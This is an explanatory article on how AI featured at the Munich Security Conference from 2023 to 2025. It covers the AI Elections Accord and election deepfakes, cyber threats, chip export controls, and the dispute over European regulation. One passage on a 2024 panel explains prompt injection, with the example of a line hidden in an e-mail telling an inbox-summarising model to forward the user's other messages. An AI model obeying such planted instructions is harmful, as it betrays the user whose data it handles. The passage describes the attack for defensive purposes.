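# Artificial intelligence at the Munich Security Conference, 2023–2025

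## How the conference works and how much of its programme concerned AI

The Munich Security Conference is a yearly meeting on foreign and defence policy, held over three days in February at the Hotel Bayerischer Hof in Munich. It brings together heads of government, ministers, legislators, military officers and intelligence chiefs with company executives, researchers and campaigners. Between 2023 and 2025, speakers there discussed artificial intelligence (AI) as a means of deception and cyberattack, a source of rivalry between states and a military danger. It is harder to establish how much of the programme concerned AI compared with wars, alliances and climate, partly because several other events are held in Munich the same week.

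Ewald-Heinrich von Kleist called the first meeting in November 1963 as a transatlantic gathering on military affairs, named the *Wehrkundetagung*. The organisers now define security much more broadly, to include economic, environmental and human questions. The Munich Security Conference's *Annual Report 2024* put attendance at the sixtieth meeting at more than 500. For 2025, the news agency RBC-Ukraine's guide *Munich Conference 2025* (2025) put expected attendance at more than 60 heads of state and government and over 100 ministers. The German diplomat Christoph Heusgen chaired the meetings from 2023 to 2025.

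*Die Münchner Sicherheitskonferenz*, a background dossier from the Austrian Parliament, describes the conference as non-state and independent. It receives money and help from the German government and many corporate sponsors, according to *The 'Munich Spirit'*, a preview of the 2024 meeting by The Record, a news site that covers computer security.

The Munich Security Conference issues no joint declaration, final communiqué or binding resolution, and The Record's reporter thought this made the value of the conversations hard to assess. A minister's remarks about AI on a panel there do not commit a government, and no agreed text records what the participants concluded. The available sources are speeches, recordings, the organisers' own accounts, and documents that others choose to release in Munich that weekend. The last group includes the AI Elections Accord of 16 February 2024, in which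 technology companies, but not the conference as a body, pledged to counter deceptive AI content in that year's elections.

### What is public and what is not

*One Month to Go* (2025), the Munich Security Conference's preview of that year's meeting, divides the programme into three parts: the main programme, which the organisers put together themselves; around 200 official side events; and dozens of events open to the public. Under the "Munich Rule", which covers all three parts, the organisers ask participants to engage with each other and not to lecture.

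How much an outsider can learn about a session in the main programme depends on its format. Speeches and panels on the main stages are the best documented. Reporters could not sit in the main hall in 2025, according to the Munich Security Conference's *Press Information* for that year, and only a few people, mostly photographers, could watch the first five minutes of selected sessions. But the Bavarian public broadcaster broadcast the main hall live, and the organisers promised to post the recordings. Townhalls, "conversations" and sessions in a space called the Public Square had 60 to 90 participants in the room, were on the record and included questions from the audience. The organisers admitted up to ten journalists to townhalls and Public Square sessions in 2025. Recordings of these smaller sessions are more scattered. The *Press Information* for 2024 directed journalists to the European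 Broadcasting Union for townhalls and to the organisers' own staff for most other rooms.

Each roundtable brings 15 to 30 invited people together off the record. The organisers advertised a live stream of the "entire" main programme in 2025, but it can hardly have included the roundtables. The printed agenda for 2022 gives each roundtable's title and room but no names, so the public record of a roundtable on AI would be little more than its title. Some of the weekend's most important talks, particularly those between defence organisations and intelligence agencies, do not appear on the public agenda, The Record reported.

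Side events are sessions that partners such as think tanks, ministries, universities and companies run around the conference. The Munich Security Conference's *List of Selected Side Events* (2023) includes a Ditchley Foundation breakfast on decision-making in wartime and a Boston Consulting Group lunch on military recruitment. The organisers also host or co-host some side events, including the yearly Innovation Night on defence technology, which they run with the German armed forces' Cyber Innovation Hub. In 2025 it took place in the main hall of the Bayerischer Hof on the evening before the conference opened, so a session's room does not reliably show whether it belonged to the main programme.

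Much of the AI discussion that the press places "at Munich" took place at events outside the main programme. In 2024 Aspen Institute Germany and Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a panel titled "AI and Geopolitical Competition: Are We Missing a Golden Opportunity?" The following day's coverage could also draw on a discussion that GZERO Media staged for its own series and wrote up as *How to protect elections in the age of AI* (2024). In 2025 an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich held a panel on AI in violent conflict at the Amerikahaus, a cultural centre in the city, and thanked the conference for its support in its report (IEAI, 2025).

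The Munich Cyber Security Conference is separate from the Munich Security Conference. Security Network Munich, a local not-for-profit association, organises the invitation-only meeting near the Bayerischer Hof on the Thursday and Friday of the same week, and it ends about when the larger conference begins. Many of its guests attend both. In 2024 they included the director of the FBI, the US secretary of homeland security and the heads of the German and French cybersecurity agencies. AI had a firmer place on its agenda than on that of the larger conference. One of the three questions that The Record listed for 2024 was how nations should approach AI's threats and opportunities. In 2025, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Munich Cyber Security Conference 2025* (2025), speakers called for greater use of AI in defending computer networks.

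Press reports can blur the line between the Munich Security Conference and the events around it. *Munich Cyber Security and Security Conferences 2025* (Martin, Antoniuk and Temple-Raston, 2025) covered the Munich Cyber Security Conference and the Munich Security Conference on a single page of live updates. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, spoke at both that week, and an account in the German technology press covers both appearances within a few paragraphs. POLITICO's newsletter *JD Vance brings culture war to Europe* (2025) listed the conference's Saturday highlights directly above the programme of POLITICO's own "pub" in a nearby hotel, where some of the same senators and the same NATO secretary-general were due to appear.

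Companies come to Munich as sponsors, hosts and speakers, and at least one AI developer, Google, has also had an executive on one of the conference's own bodies. The 2022 agenda lists Kent Walker, Google's president for global affairs, as a member of the Security Innovation Board, and *MSC 2025* (Ermert, 2025) still described him as one. In 2024 the organisers listed the board as one of five standing initiatives, alongside a food security task force and a consultation group on the Middle East. Walker spoke on a main-stage panel about disinformation in 2022 and on a panel about AI in 2025. Google has a large stake in how governments treat AI, but his membership does not show that the company helped choose the conference's topics.

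### The 2022 meeting as a baseline

The meeting of February 2022, the last before the period covered here, is a useful point of comparison. *MSC 2022 Recap* (Pauly and Carr, 2022), an article by two members of the conference's staff, reported that an "unprecedentedly large share" of the core agenda had gone to technology. This covered supply chains for advanced hardware, cyber and hybrid warfare, AI and cryptocurrencies, but the article gave no figure for the share.

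Pauly and Carr reported that Russia's imminent invasion of Ukraine hung over most of the conference but was nearly absent from the technology sessions, except where these dealt with cyberattacks and disinformation. They attributed this to a shared sense that Russia was far from a leader in the newest technologies. China mattered most in those sessions. Policymakers wanted computer chip factories in friendly countries, while industry heads warned against interfering too much with a finely tuned international supply chain. Participants repeatedly worried that regulation in keeping with democratic values might slow innovation and hand China the lead. Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament, wanted democracies to respond by setting a global standard together.

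AI was discussed mainly as a military and security asset that raised ethical problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alex Karp, the head of the data-analysis company Palantir, both stressed what it could do for defence, and Schmidt expected its spread to become a problem comparable to nuclear proliferation.

The complete agenda of the Munich Security Conference (2022) can be used to check the word "unprecedentedly", or at least to measure AI's share of the programme. The count covers only the main programme and excludes welcome and closing remarks, meals and coffee breaks. A session counts as an AI session only if its title or official description mentions AI.

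That leaves 46 sessions: 24 on the two main stages, eight townhalls, eight roundtables and six conversations. One of the 46, or about 2 per cent, has AI in its title: the "Conversation on the Future of AI", which Maydell joined in person and Schmidt by video link. It ran from ten to eleven on the Saturday night in the hotel's roof-garden lounge, at the same time as a late session on military interventions in the main hall.

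A looser rule gives a different picture. Five further titles concern digital technology in some form: a roundtable on semiconductor supply, a half-hour exchange on technology competition between a European commissioner and the head of the chip company Qualcomm, the disinformation panel, a session on cryptocurrencies, and a conversation with Karp on data and democracy. With these the share rises to six in 46, or 13 per cent. So the meeting that the organisers considered their most technological so far gave about an eighth of its sessions to technology by title, and a single late-evening hour to AI by name. (Speakers brought AI into other sessions as well, Karp's among them, and no count of titles can register that.)

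### From 2023 to 2025

There is less evidence for the later meetings. The organisers post each year's agenda and main-stage recordings on a page such as the Munich Security Conference's *Agenda and Recordings* for 2023, and a full count would have to start there. Their annual summaries and press releases give themes and, for 2024, a rough total of sessions, which is not enough to calculate AI's share of the programme. The table therefore lists the complete 2022 figures alongside what these documents and one speaker's office establish for 2023–2025.

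| Year | Sessions in the main programme | AI sessions by title or description | Format and speakers | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 46 | "Conversation on the Future of AI" | Conversation: Eva Maydell, Eric Schmidt; moderator Jeanne Meserve | 2% |
| 2023 | No total in the organisers' summary | Summary names none | – | No basis for a figure |
| 2024 | About 60 | Summary names none | – | No basis for a figure |
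| 2025 | No total in the organisers' preview | Panel on AI and democracy | Panel, place in the programme uncertain: Claudia Plattner, Henna Virkkunen, Kent Walker, Amba Kak; moderator Gina Neff | No basis for a figure |

The blanks for 2023 and 2024 mean that the organisers did not think AI worth mentioning in their retrospective accounts of the main conference, which is some evidence of their priorities. The programme may still have included sessions on AI.

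The Munich Security Conference's *Annual Report 2023* leads with Russia's war against Ukraine and China's conduct in East Asia, then turns to the Indo-Pacific, the Sahel, climate and food crises and nuclear proliferation. AI is missing from these topics and from the "broader and emerging" challenges listed in Heusgen's foreword (energy, climate, food, cyber and economic security). The 2023 meeting took place less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its programme may have been drawn up too early to include generative AI. That does not explain the report's omission, since it covers events up to December 2023, when the subject was hard to avoid. The conference's earlier debrief, *Searching for a Common Vision* (2023), describes trying to do justice to the "full panoply of security issues", and begins with the rivalry between the United States and China and accountability for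 war crimes.

The organisers still worked on technology outside the main conference. In May 2023 they held a roundtable in Tokyo on technological competition and security. In September they held another in Brussels on cyber security and the European Union's new technology rules, where participants broadly agreed that the transatlantic partners were in a strategic technology rivalry with China. Both were small meetings held months after the main conference, and they are not included in the count.

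The 2024 summary follows the same pattern. It opens with the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, news of which reached Munich as the conference began, and goes on to aid to Ukraine, doubts about American commitment to Europe, Gaza, and poorer countries' complaints about Western double standards. It omits the AI Elections Accord, although the companies had announced it on the opening day and it was probably the most concrete development on AI at any of the three meetings. The main programme had about sixty sessions, so each session on AI would have made up a little under 2 per cent of it. AI alone would have needed four or five sessions to reach half of technology's share in 2022.

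The organisers' own plans for 2025 did include AI. Their preview listed "the future of AI" among Friday's themes, after global governance, finance, democratic resilience, climate, nuclear security and hybrid threats. AI was not among the themes for Saturday, which covered international order and regional conflicts, or Sunday, which covered Europe. The US State Department also listed AI among the meeting's key topics, behind the war in Ukraine.

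Only one AI session that year has a full list of speakers, the panel in the table. Plattner heads Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), whose *Munich Security Conference* (2025) describes the discussion under the heading "What will AI do to our democracy?" Kak is co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, and Neff directs a centre on technology and democracy at Cambridge. The panel's seniority suggests a main-programme session, but the BSI gave neither the official title nor the format, and dated the event to the Saturday, a day after the slot the organisers had announced for AI. POLITICO's highlights for that Saturday list fourteen main-programme sessions, but the panel is not among them and none has AI in its title. Either the panel belonged to another part of the programme or the newsletter's editors did not count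 it as a highlight.

Session titles probably understate AI's presence most in 2025. Ermert, who covered that year's meeting for the German technology site heise, reported that many discussions there were about European regulation, particularly of AI, including exchanges on the first day between a Palantir executive and a European commissioner.

The next meeting opened on 13 February 2026. The Next Web's *Munich 2026* (2026) described AI and cyber risks as being on the conference agenda alongside "tanks and treaties". A side-event panel at the Amerikahaus on autonomy and deterrence also covered AI (IEAI, 2026).

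## AI as a means of deceiving voters and attacking computer systems

Speakers at the 2024 meeting discussed how hostile states, criminals and campaigners might use AI. They said that generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video) lets almost anyone fake a candidate's voice or face, and that AI lets attackers exploit software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Unlike a successful attack on a power grid, a faked recording does harm only if voters believe it. The worry about fakes led technology companies to make a written pledge, the AI Elections Accord.

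### The AI Elections Accord

The companies announced the accord on the conference's opening day, 16 February 2024. Executives from Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok gathered in Munich for the launch, and twelve other companies also signed, according to the Associated Press report *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024).

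In its account of the launch, the Munich Security Conference (2024) quoted seven executives, four politicians and its chairman, Christoph Heusgen, but did not record the session's format. The executives' words read like prepared statements, while the politicians seem to have spoken in the room. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the prime minister of Greece, was encouraged that everyone was "sitting around the table" and treating the threat as real. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that AI had not created election deception but that companies must keep it from helping deception flourish. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, welcomed the voluntary steps and added that the Commission would insist on full compliance with the law. Mark Warner, who chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee, understood from the companies' remarks that they were willing to mark AI content so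 that voters could recognise a fake.

The companies said they were acting that year because more than 40 countries were due to hold elections, with "more than four billion people" choosing their leaders. That is about half of humanity, children included, so the figure must be the total population of those countries, not the number of voters. Farooq and de Vreese, in *Generative AI and Disinformation in 2024 Elections*, counted almost two billion eligible voters in over 70 countries.

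*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) covers realistic recordings and pictures made with AI that mislead people about how a candidate, election official or other important figure in an election looks, sounds or behaves, or that misinform voters about when, where or how to vote. It excludes text, as well as models meant for research or mainly for business customers. The signatories committed to eight steps through 2024: developing technology to identify AI content or certify where content came from; assessing their models for the risk of misuse; seeking to detect deceptive content on their platforms; seeking to address it "appropriately"; sharing practices and tools with one another; telling the public what they were doing; consulting outside experts and civil society; and supporting public education.

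The commitments are voluntary, and the signatories named no body to enforce them. In *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, Bond (2024) observed that the agreement largely described work already under way. O'Brien and Swenson thought its vagueness had probably helped win over such different companies. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, defended the loose wording to them, saying that each company rightly had its own content policies and that nobody was trying to impose a "straitjacket". The next day, at the event GZERO Media held with Microsoft, Smith said of the accord that he thought the problem could be managed but not completely solved, and that candidates would get a way to report fakes of themselves. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, called the pledge a "first step".

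The Munich Security Conference's own pages give different numbers of signatories to the accord. Twenty companies signed at the launch, and Global Compliance News (2024) listed them all. The conference's *Technology* page gives 25 as the number that pledged at the 2024 meeting, while its later page, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, lists 27. The seven that were not on the launch list are Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and ZEFR. Companies evidently kept joining after February, and 25 is most likely an intermediate total that the organisers attached to the launch by mistake. Midjourney, a popular image generator whose absence O'Brien and Swenson noted at the time, is on neither list.

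### One recording under the accord

Days before Slovakia's election of September 2023, a fake audio clip made with AI spread on social media. In it, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Fact-checkers rushed to expose the clip, but people had already shared it widely. No signatory of the accord broke a promise over the clip, which predates it, but the case is a fair test of how much the promise is worth.

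If the forger had used a signatory's public voice-cloning tool, the company would have been "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to the clip, "as appropriate". This could be a watermark, which is a signal within the sound that software can read, or signed metadata, which is a record of origin attached to the file. The accord would not have obliged the company to refuse to clone a politician's voice. The forger could also have used a company outside the accord, or a freely downloadable model with its safeguards removed. Governing's *Big Tech's New Rules of the Road for AI and Elections* quotes a critic who raised the problem of unsecured open-source systems. The accord mentions signatories' "open foundational models", but a company has little control over a model that someone else has downloaded and altered.

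A social media company that had signed would then have had to try to detect the clip, for example by reading a watermark, running detection software, using moderators or taking reports from the public. The signatories set no target for how many fakes a platform should catch. They limited the commitment to content intended for public distribution, so a clip shared in private chats would probably fall outside it.

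Once the platform had found the clip, it might have labeled it as AI-generated. It could also have chosen another response, since the companies did not commit to banning or removing fakes. They promised "swift and proportionate responses" as a goal but set no deadline, and in a case like Slovakia's, a label added after the vote would have been useless. The platform would also have had to take care to protect satire and political expression. Afterwards, it would have owed the public some account of its policies, but not of how it had handled this clip.

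A second fake, in January 2024, reached voters by telephone, where social media platforms could not detect or label it. Automated calls in New Hampshire used an AI-generated voice of President Joe Biden to urge voters not to vote in the Democratic primary. Bond reported that researchers believed the voice came from the technology of ElevenLabs, which later signed the accord. According to TechInformed, the political consultant who commissioned the calls faced a $6 million fine and criminal charges, and the US communications regulator ruled AI voices in such calls illegal. The ruling did not cover fakes on social media or in campaign advertisements, where American voters still depended largely on the companies' own policies.

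### Attacks on computer systems

The claim about cyberattacks came up in a panel discussion called "HackGPT? Cybersecurity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". The main account of it is *Claudia Plattner discussed with security experts the risks associated with hybrid threats* (2024), a press release from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. It describes a panel of international security experts and senior people from technology companies, but names only Plattner, the agency's president. A photograph shows her with Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, so he probably took part. It is unclear whether the panel was a townhall, another main-programme format or a side event.

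Plattner's first point was that attackers can use AI to exploit a newly discovered flaw within days or even hours. Defensive systems must therefore work at least as quickly, she said, and AI can help them do it.

Plattner's second point concerned attacks on AI systems themselves. In a prompt injection, an attacker gives a language model instructions that override what its operator intended. The attacker can type them in directly or hide them in something the model will read, such as an e-mail or a web page. For example, a model that summarises someone's inbox might read a line in one message telling it to forward the others. The model receives both the owner's request and the attacker's line as text, and may act on both. To limit the damage, Plattner recommended putting only necessary information into such tools and stopping unauthorised people from reaching sensitive data through them. She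 thought technology companies would have to work on this together.

Finally, she wanted governments and companies to cooperate so that defenders had enough people who understood AI. The panel expected widespread disinformation and attacks on critical infrastructure, and saw the year's elections as a likely occasion for both.

Google was more optimistic about defenders' prospects. In *Working together to address AI risks and opportunities at MSC*, published for the same meeting, the company argued that AI could give defenders a "decisive advantage", and announced $2 million for security research and a programme for start-ups. Google sells security services, so it had an interest in that forecast. Plattner asked only that defenders keep up. Neither account gives supporting figures, such as how long attackers took to exploit a flaw before and after they had AI. Martin and colleagues reported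 that at the separate Munich Cyber Security Conference that week, the US deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, proposed deterring criminals from using AI in cyberattacks with stiffer sentences.

### What happened in the 2024 elections

Shortly after the Munich launch, Jourová likened AI-enabled disinformation to an "atomic bomb." Eight months after the launch, Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler concluded in the Munich Security Conference's *AI-pocalypse Now?* (2024) that AI-enabled election disinformation had been less common and less effective through September than most people had expected. They found that it had not caused the kind of damage Jourová's comparison implied, at least not yet.

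The cases came from press reports and other institutes' research, and some were plainly hostile. The fake Biden call reached up to 25,000 New Hampshire voters. In Taiwan, deepfake videos promoted a false "secret history" of the outgoing president. Microsoft traced them to a China-based group and said this was the first case it had confirmed of a state using AI material to influence a foreign election. Campaigns used generative AI most in Pakistan, Indonesia and India, but mainly to have candidates speak languages they did not know or to recreate the voices of jailed or dead politicians. In Britain, only a handful of AI items went viral.

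Carr and Köhler then compared election results with what polls had predicted, and saw no clear sign that AI had swung any of them. Polls often miss by a few points, so this comparison would not detect a fake that swayed one voter in a hundred. It also did not settle the case of Slovakia, where Progressive Slovakia suffered an upset defeat days after the fake recording appeared. They could say only that the recording's role was uncertain. Their evidence rules out the mass deception that some had predicted, but not a small effect in a close race.

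The Atlantic Council (2024) likewise found in October that few deepfakes had had the impact observers feared, and that people treated most of them as memes. It also thought there were almost certainly undiscovered state operations using AI. After the American election, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) also reported no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of any major vote.

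Carr and Köhler offered four explanations for why so little happened. First, laws and company safeguards had made deception harder. Second, campaigns feared for their reputations. Third, most voters in polarised countries have firm preferences, and disinformation mainly reaches people who are already partisan. Fourth, experienced deceivers could still do well enough with misleading edits of real footage. Research on voters supports the third explanation. The first is weaker. Carr and Köhler wrote that the accord had "likely" raised the barrier to deception, but they admitted that the companies' efforts looked piecemeal, and they were writing for the organisation that had convened the accord.

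The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that had praised the accord at its launch, used three sets of company reports to try to find out what the signatories had done: replies to a letter Warner sent in May 2024, updates for the accord's website in September, and answers to the center's own questions in December. It rated each company's relevant commitments as met, partly met, or not reported. About 85 per cent of the companies had given Warner some information, but fewer than half had contributed to the website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. On average, a company's report covered about two thirds of the eight commitments.

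These figures measure only the companies' reporting, not their actions. The Brennan Center relied on the companies' own accounts and could not check them, because the signatories had not agreed on common measures or an outside audit. Some reports were specific, such as Google's account of a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers, but X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation without describing any particular measures. Adobe's entry in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* begins with its role in founding two groups that work on tracing the origin of content, both of which predate the accord. So nobody can say how many fakes, if any, the pledge prevented.

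Carr and Köhler did not expect the calm to last. They worried about chatbots that act as companions, since people more readily believe false information from someone they trust. They also described the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. An Indian candidate dismissed a clip in which he criticised his own party, although fact-checkers found it authentic. At the launch, Dana Rao of Adobe had called for campaigns to teach people that they "can't trust everything they see and hear online", though that lesson also makes such denials easier.

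### Vance's speech and the replies

At the February 2025 meeting, the conference and the Democracy and Culture Foundation held a roundtable for 25 people on the accord and the future of AI and elections. A more widely heard argument about disinformation took place on the main stage, where the US vice-president, JD Vance, said on 14 February that Europe's greatest danger was its own retreat from free speech and democracy, not Russia or China.

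Vance's main example was Romania, whose constitutional court had annulled a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence reports of Russian interference. He called the evidence "flimsy suspicions" (Franke, 2025, *Munich Security Conference 2025 Speech by JD Vance and Selected Reactions*). He agreed that Russia was wrong to buy social media advertisements to influence a vote, but argued that if "a few hundred thousand dollars of digital advertising" could destroy a democracy, it had not been very strong to begin with. He attacked a former European commissioner, whom Romania Insider (2025) identified as Thierry Breton, for seeming pleased at the annulment. Vance described "misinformation" and "disinformation" as "Soviet-era words" that entrenched interests used to shield themselves from views they disliked. He also accused the Biden administration of bullying social media companies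 into censorship.

The printed speech, which has one marked cut near the start, does not mention AI, a subject Vance had addressed in Paris earlier that week. His argument still bears on the accord, but somewhat indirectly, because he was objecting to governments that suppress opinions or cancel votes, while the companies had promised to look for forgeries and perhaps label them. His view that a sound democracy can withstand foreign advertising is fairly consistent with Carr and Köhler's finding that most voters are hard to sway. That finding cannot settle whether the Romanian court was right, because the answer depends on what happened in that particular campaign.

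Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, rewrote his remarks to reply to Vance about two hours later. He understood Vance to be comparing parts of Europe with authoritarian regimes and called this unacceptable. He said that the far-right AfD could campaign like any other party and that outlets that spread Russian propaganda could attend the German government's press conferences. He was also the one who brought up AI, as a field in which Europe needed to keep its technological advantage for defence. On the Saturday, the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, rejected outside interference on the AfD's behalf and defended rules that, in his view, protect freedom without restricting it. Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, thought the Americans were trying "to pick a fight" with their friends.

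Others conceded part of the argument. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, answered "Absolutely" when a moderator suggested that interference works only where people already have grievances, and said the rising cost of living had left voters open to misinformation. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Moscow who spoke at POLITICO's venue outside the main programme, considered Romania a legitimate subject. But he thought it wrong to rank such matters above the threat from Russia, and hypocritical of an administration whose president had refused to accept his own defeat in 2020.

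Friedrich Merz, then leader of the German opposition, came closest to addressing what governments may do about false content online. He said that speech would remain free, but that "fake news, hate, and offenses" would stay subject to legal limits under the control of independent courts. He added that European law applies to every company doing business in Europe, wherever it is based.

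## Competition with China and the dispute over European regulation

Participants at the 2022 meeting had worried that regulating AI might give China the lead. By 2025 American speakers had turned this worry into a demand that democracies, and Europe above all, regulate AI less. They argued that AI will determine which countries are rich and militarily strong, that China is the country democracies have to beat, and that rules slow down the companies that must obey them.

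The Biden administration treated AI as decisive and China as the rival, but it responded with more regulation, limiting the chips that companies could sell abroad. Calls to loosen Europe's own rules grew much louder after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. On 11 February, three days before the Munich meeting opened, Vice-President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also complained about the burden of European digital rules on American companies and warned against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments.

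### What kind of lead in AI matters

The *Munich Security Report 2024*, the organisers' background volume, subtitled "Lose-Lose?", argues that governments increasingly care less about what they gain from cooperation than about whether others gain more. In the technology chapter, Jintro Pauly expected AI to be "a key determinant of geopolitical power in the coming decades".

Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, made a similar point in 2025. In remarks the agency published, she described technology as a third power that connects the other two, the economy and security, because the same AI can improve a business process or control a drone. She said a country that failed to use it would face economic decline and then social strain.

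Speakers questioned what kind of lead in AI matters. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, told the separate Munich Cyber Security Conference in 2025 that the side that integrated AI fastest would win. Martin and colleagues reported that he thought this depended on people "who think differently" and can make AI add to human expertise instead of replacing it. On that view, a country could build the best models and still lose if it used them badly.

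It was also unclear who was ahead. Pauly noted that Chinese institutions produced 40 per cent of the world's AI journal articles in 2021, against 10 per cent for American ones. But investors funded 542 new AI companies in the United States in 2022 and only 160 in China. Both measures are crude, because they don't account for the quality of the articles or the size of the companies.

### Chips, export controls and China's reply

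At the 2023 and 2024 meetings, the rivalry over AI was largely about chips. The conference's 2023 debrief described semiconductors and their raw materials as a central target of government intervention worldwide. The transatlantic trade dispute that year was instead about American green subsidies and the European Union's planned carbon charge on imports.

Export controls on chips work because so few companies can do certain steps in making them. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a capable AI model, and a government with authority over a single indispensable supplier can cut a rival off. In "Lose-Lose?", the Munich Security Conference set out who controlled each stage for the most advanced chips in 2023:

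| Stage of production | Where control lies | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | China | 80% of gallium, 60% of germanium |
| Basic circuit designs licensed to chip designers | Britain and the United States | 90% |
| Design software | United States | 100% |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% |
| Manufacture | Taiwan (TSMC) and South Korea (Samsung) | 100% |
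| Assembly, testing and packaging | China; Taiwan | 28%; 23% of facilities |

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have tightened their controls on sales to China since 2019. On 17 October 2023, four months before the 2024 meeting, the US Commerce Department revised its rules again. According to the think tank ECIPE (2024), the department widened the criteria for restricted chips, including performance and intended use, and extended the controls to 43 more countries to stop buyers from routing chips to China through them. The department aimed to keep China from developing large AI systems for military use.

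Pauly thought the controls would probably slow China's progress in AI, but he was not sure for how long. China could restrict the minerals it dominates, or learn to make the chips itself. Its leading manufacturer, SMIC, had already produced advanced seven-nanometre chips without the newest lithography machines. It used multi-patterning, in which older machines print a single layer in several passes. This is inefficient, and Pauly doubted it would work for the next generations of chips.

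The United States and the European Union were meanwhile spending $53 billion and $43 billion, respectively, to bring manufacturing home. New factories do not remove the dependence on Chinese minerals or packaging, and they replace a very efficient supply chain with a subsidised one. Pauly's chapter fits the volume's title because both sides spend heavily and end up poorer, though perhaps safer. He considered it sensible to reduce the risks but "hardly possible" to separate the two supply chains completely.

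Several American officials who work on export controls and investment security came to Munich in 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS, DOJ, Treasury Officials Discuss Tech Security in Germany* (2024) named Matthew Axelrod, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, Matthew Olsen of the Justice Department and Paul Rosen of the Treasury. Axelrod's office said only that he had taken part in "several discussions" about national security challenges. Aspen Institute Germany's *Munich Security Conference 2024* (2024) also lists an event about protecting "disruptive technologies" that American government bodies worked on with a think tank.

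China's position is easier to follow because its foreign ministry publishes the speeches of Wang Yi, the country's most senior diplomat. In 2023 he spoke on the main stage in a session called "China in the World" (Munich Security Conference, *Münchner Sicherheitskonferenz 2023, München, 18.02.2023*, 2023). He mentioned AI once in his prepared speech, *Making the World a Safer Place* (Wang, 2023), in a list of new security threats that also included energy, food, climate and biosecurity. He did not mention chips or export controls by name, but his audience would have known which policies he meant when he rejected "decoupling and cutting chains" and attempts to "politicize, weaponize and draw ideological lines" in trade, science and technology.

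A year later, in *A Staunch Force for Stability in a Turbulent World* (Wang, 2024), Wang supported an international institution under the United Nations to govern AI. He again did not mention chips, but said that anyone who tried to shut China out "in the name of de-risking" would be making a historic mistake. He asked Europe to see China as a partner and not a rival.

This is the most direct objection to treating AI as a race against China, and it came from the government with the most to gain if the controls were lifted. Wang did not say what powers the UN institution should have, or whether it could inspect Chinese laboratories. He also claimed that there was now an international consensus against decoupling. That was close to the truth if he meant a complete break between the economies, which Pauly also thought unrealistic, but it was not true of advanced chips, on which three governments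 had just spent years tightening restrictions.

Wang's idea that rivals could agree on rules had some basis. Pauly pointed out that China, the United States and the European Union had all backed the Bletchley declaration of November 2023, in which governments committed to cooperate on the risks of AI. But the declaration had not yet led to binding international rules. Pauly also warned that policymakers determined to win the race could underestimate the risks of AI, including biased recruitment software and chatbots that help people make chemical weapons.

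Wang returned in 2025 for a "Conversation with China" on the opening day, where Christoph Heusgen interviewed him (Pekingnology, *Wang Yi at Munich Security Conference*, 2025). According to the Munich Security Conference's *Media Analysis* (2025), the press mainly covered his case for a multipolar world, while Chinese media stressed partnership with Europe. On the same day, Vance ranked China below Europe's own conduct as a danger to Europe. That was awkward for his administration if it also wanted Europeans to give up their technology rules to beat China.

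The competition had more than two contestants. Pauly wrote that the European Union, Britain, India and Israel did well on several measures of AI strength. Nandan Nilekani, chairman of the Indian technology company Infosys, told the Munich Cyber Security Conference in 2025 that India would become one of AI's biggest users and developers.

### Gallagher and Zaharieva on Europe's record

Mike Gallagher of Palantir made the bluntest case against European regulation. Ermert reported his exchange with Ekaterina Zaharieva, the European commissioner for start-ups, research and innovation, on the first day of the 2025 meeting, but did not name the session, which may have been part of the main programme or a side event.

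Gallagher said that Europe could no longer rely on the size of its market to "dictate the speed of economic development". In his view, Europe was short of innovation in AI and software and risked being left behind. He said that the days of "genuflecting to Brussels" were over and that Europe's approach to regulation could put it on the losing side of a "cold war" for leadership in technology.

Gallagher had a political and a commercial stake in this view. Before joining Palantir as head of defence, he was a Republican congressman and led the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank where he is a fellow. Palantir sells data-analysis software to armed forces and governments, and would probably sell more in Europe if Europe feared falling behind and regulated less. Zaharieva was defending her own department's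 record.

She answered that the European Union has 5 per cent of the world's population but 25 per cent of its researchers, and that Europe has more patents and start-ups than the United States. She conceded that many of the start-ups move to America because they can grow better there. She said Europe should look for a path "between over-regulation and zero regulation".

Zaharieva's figures show that Europe has plenty of scientific talent, but they cover every field, and Europe's position in AI is different. Pauly counted 293 newly funded AI companies in the European Union and Britain in 2022. That is little more than half the American figure, which supports Gallagher's argument. It is also nearly twice the Chinese figure, which counts against the view that European regulation gives China its advantage.

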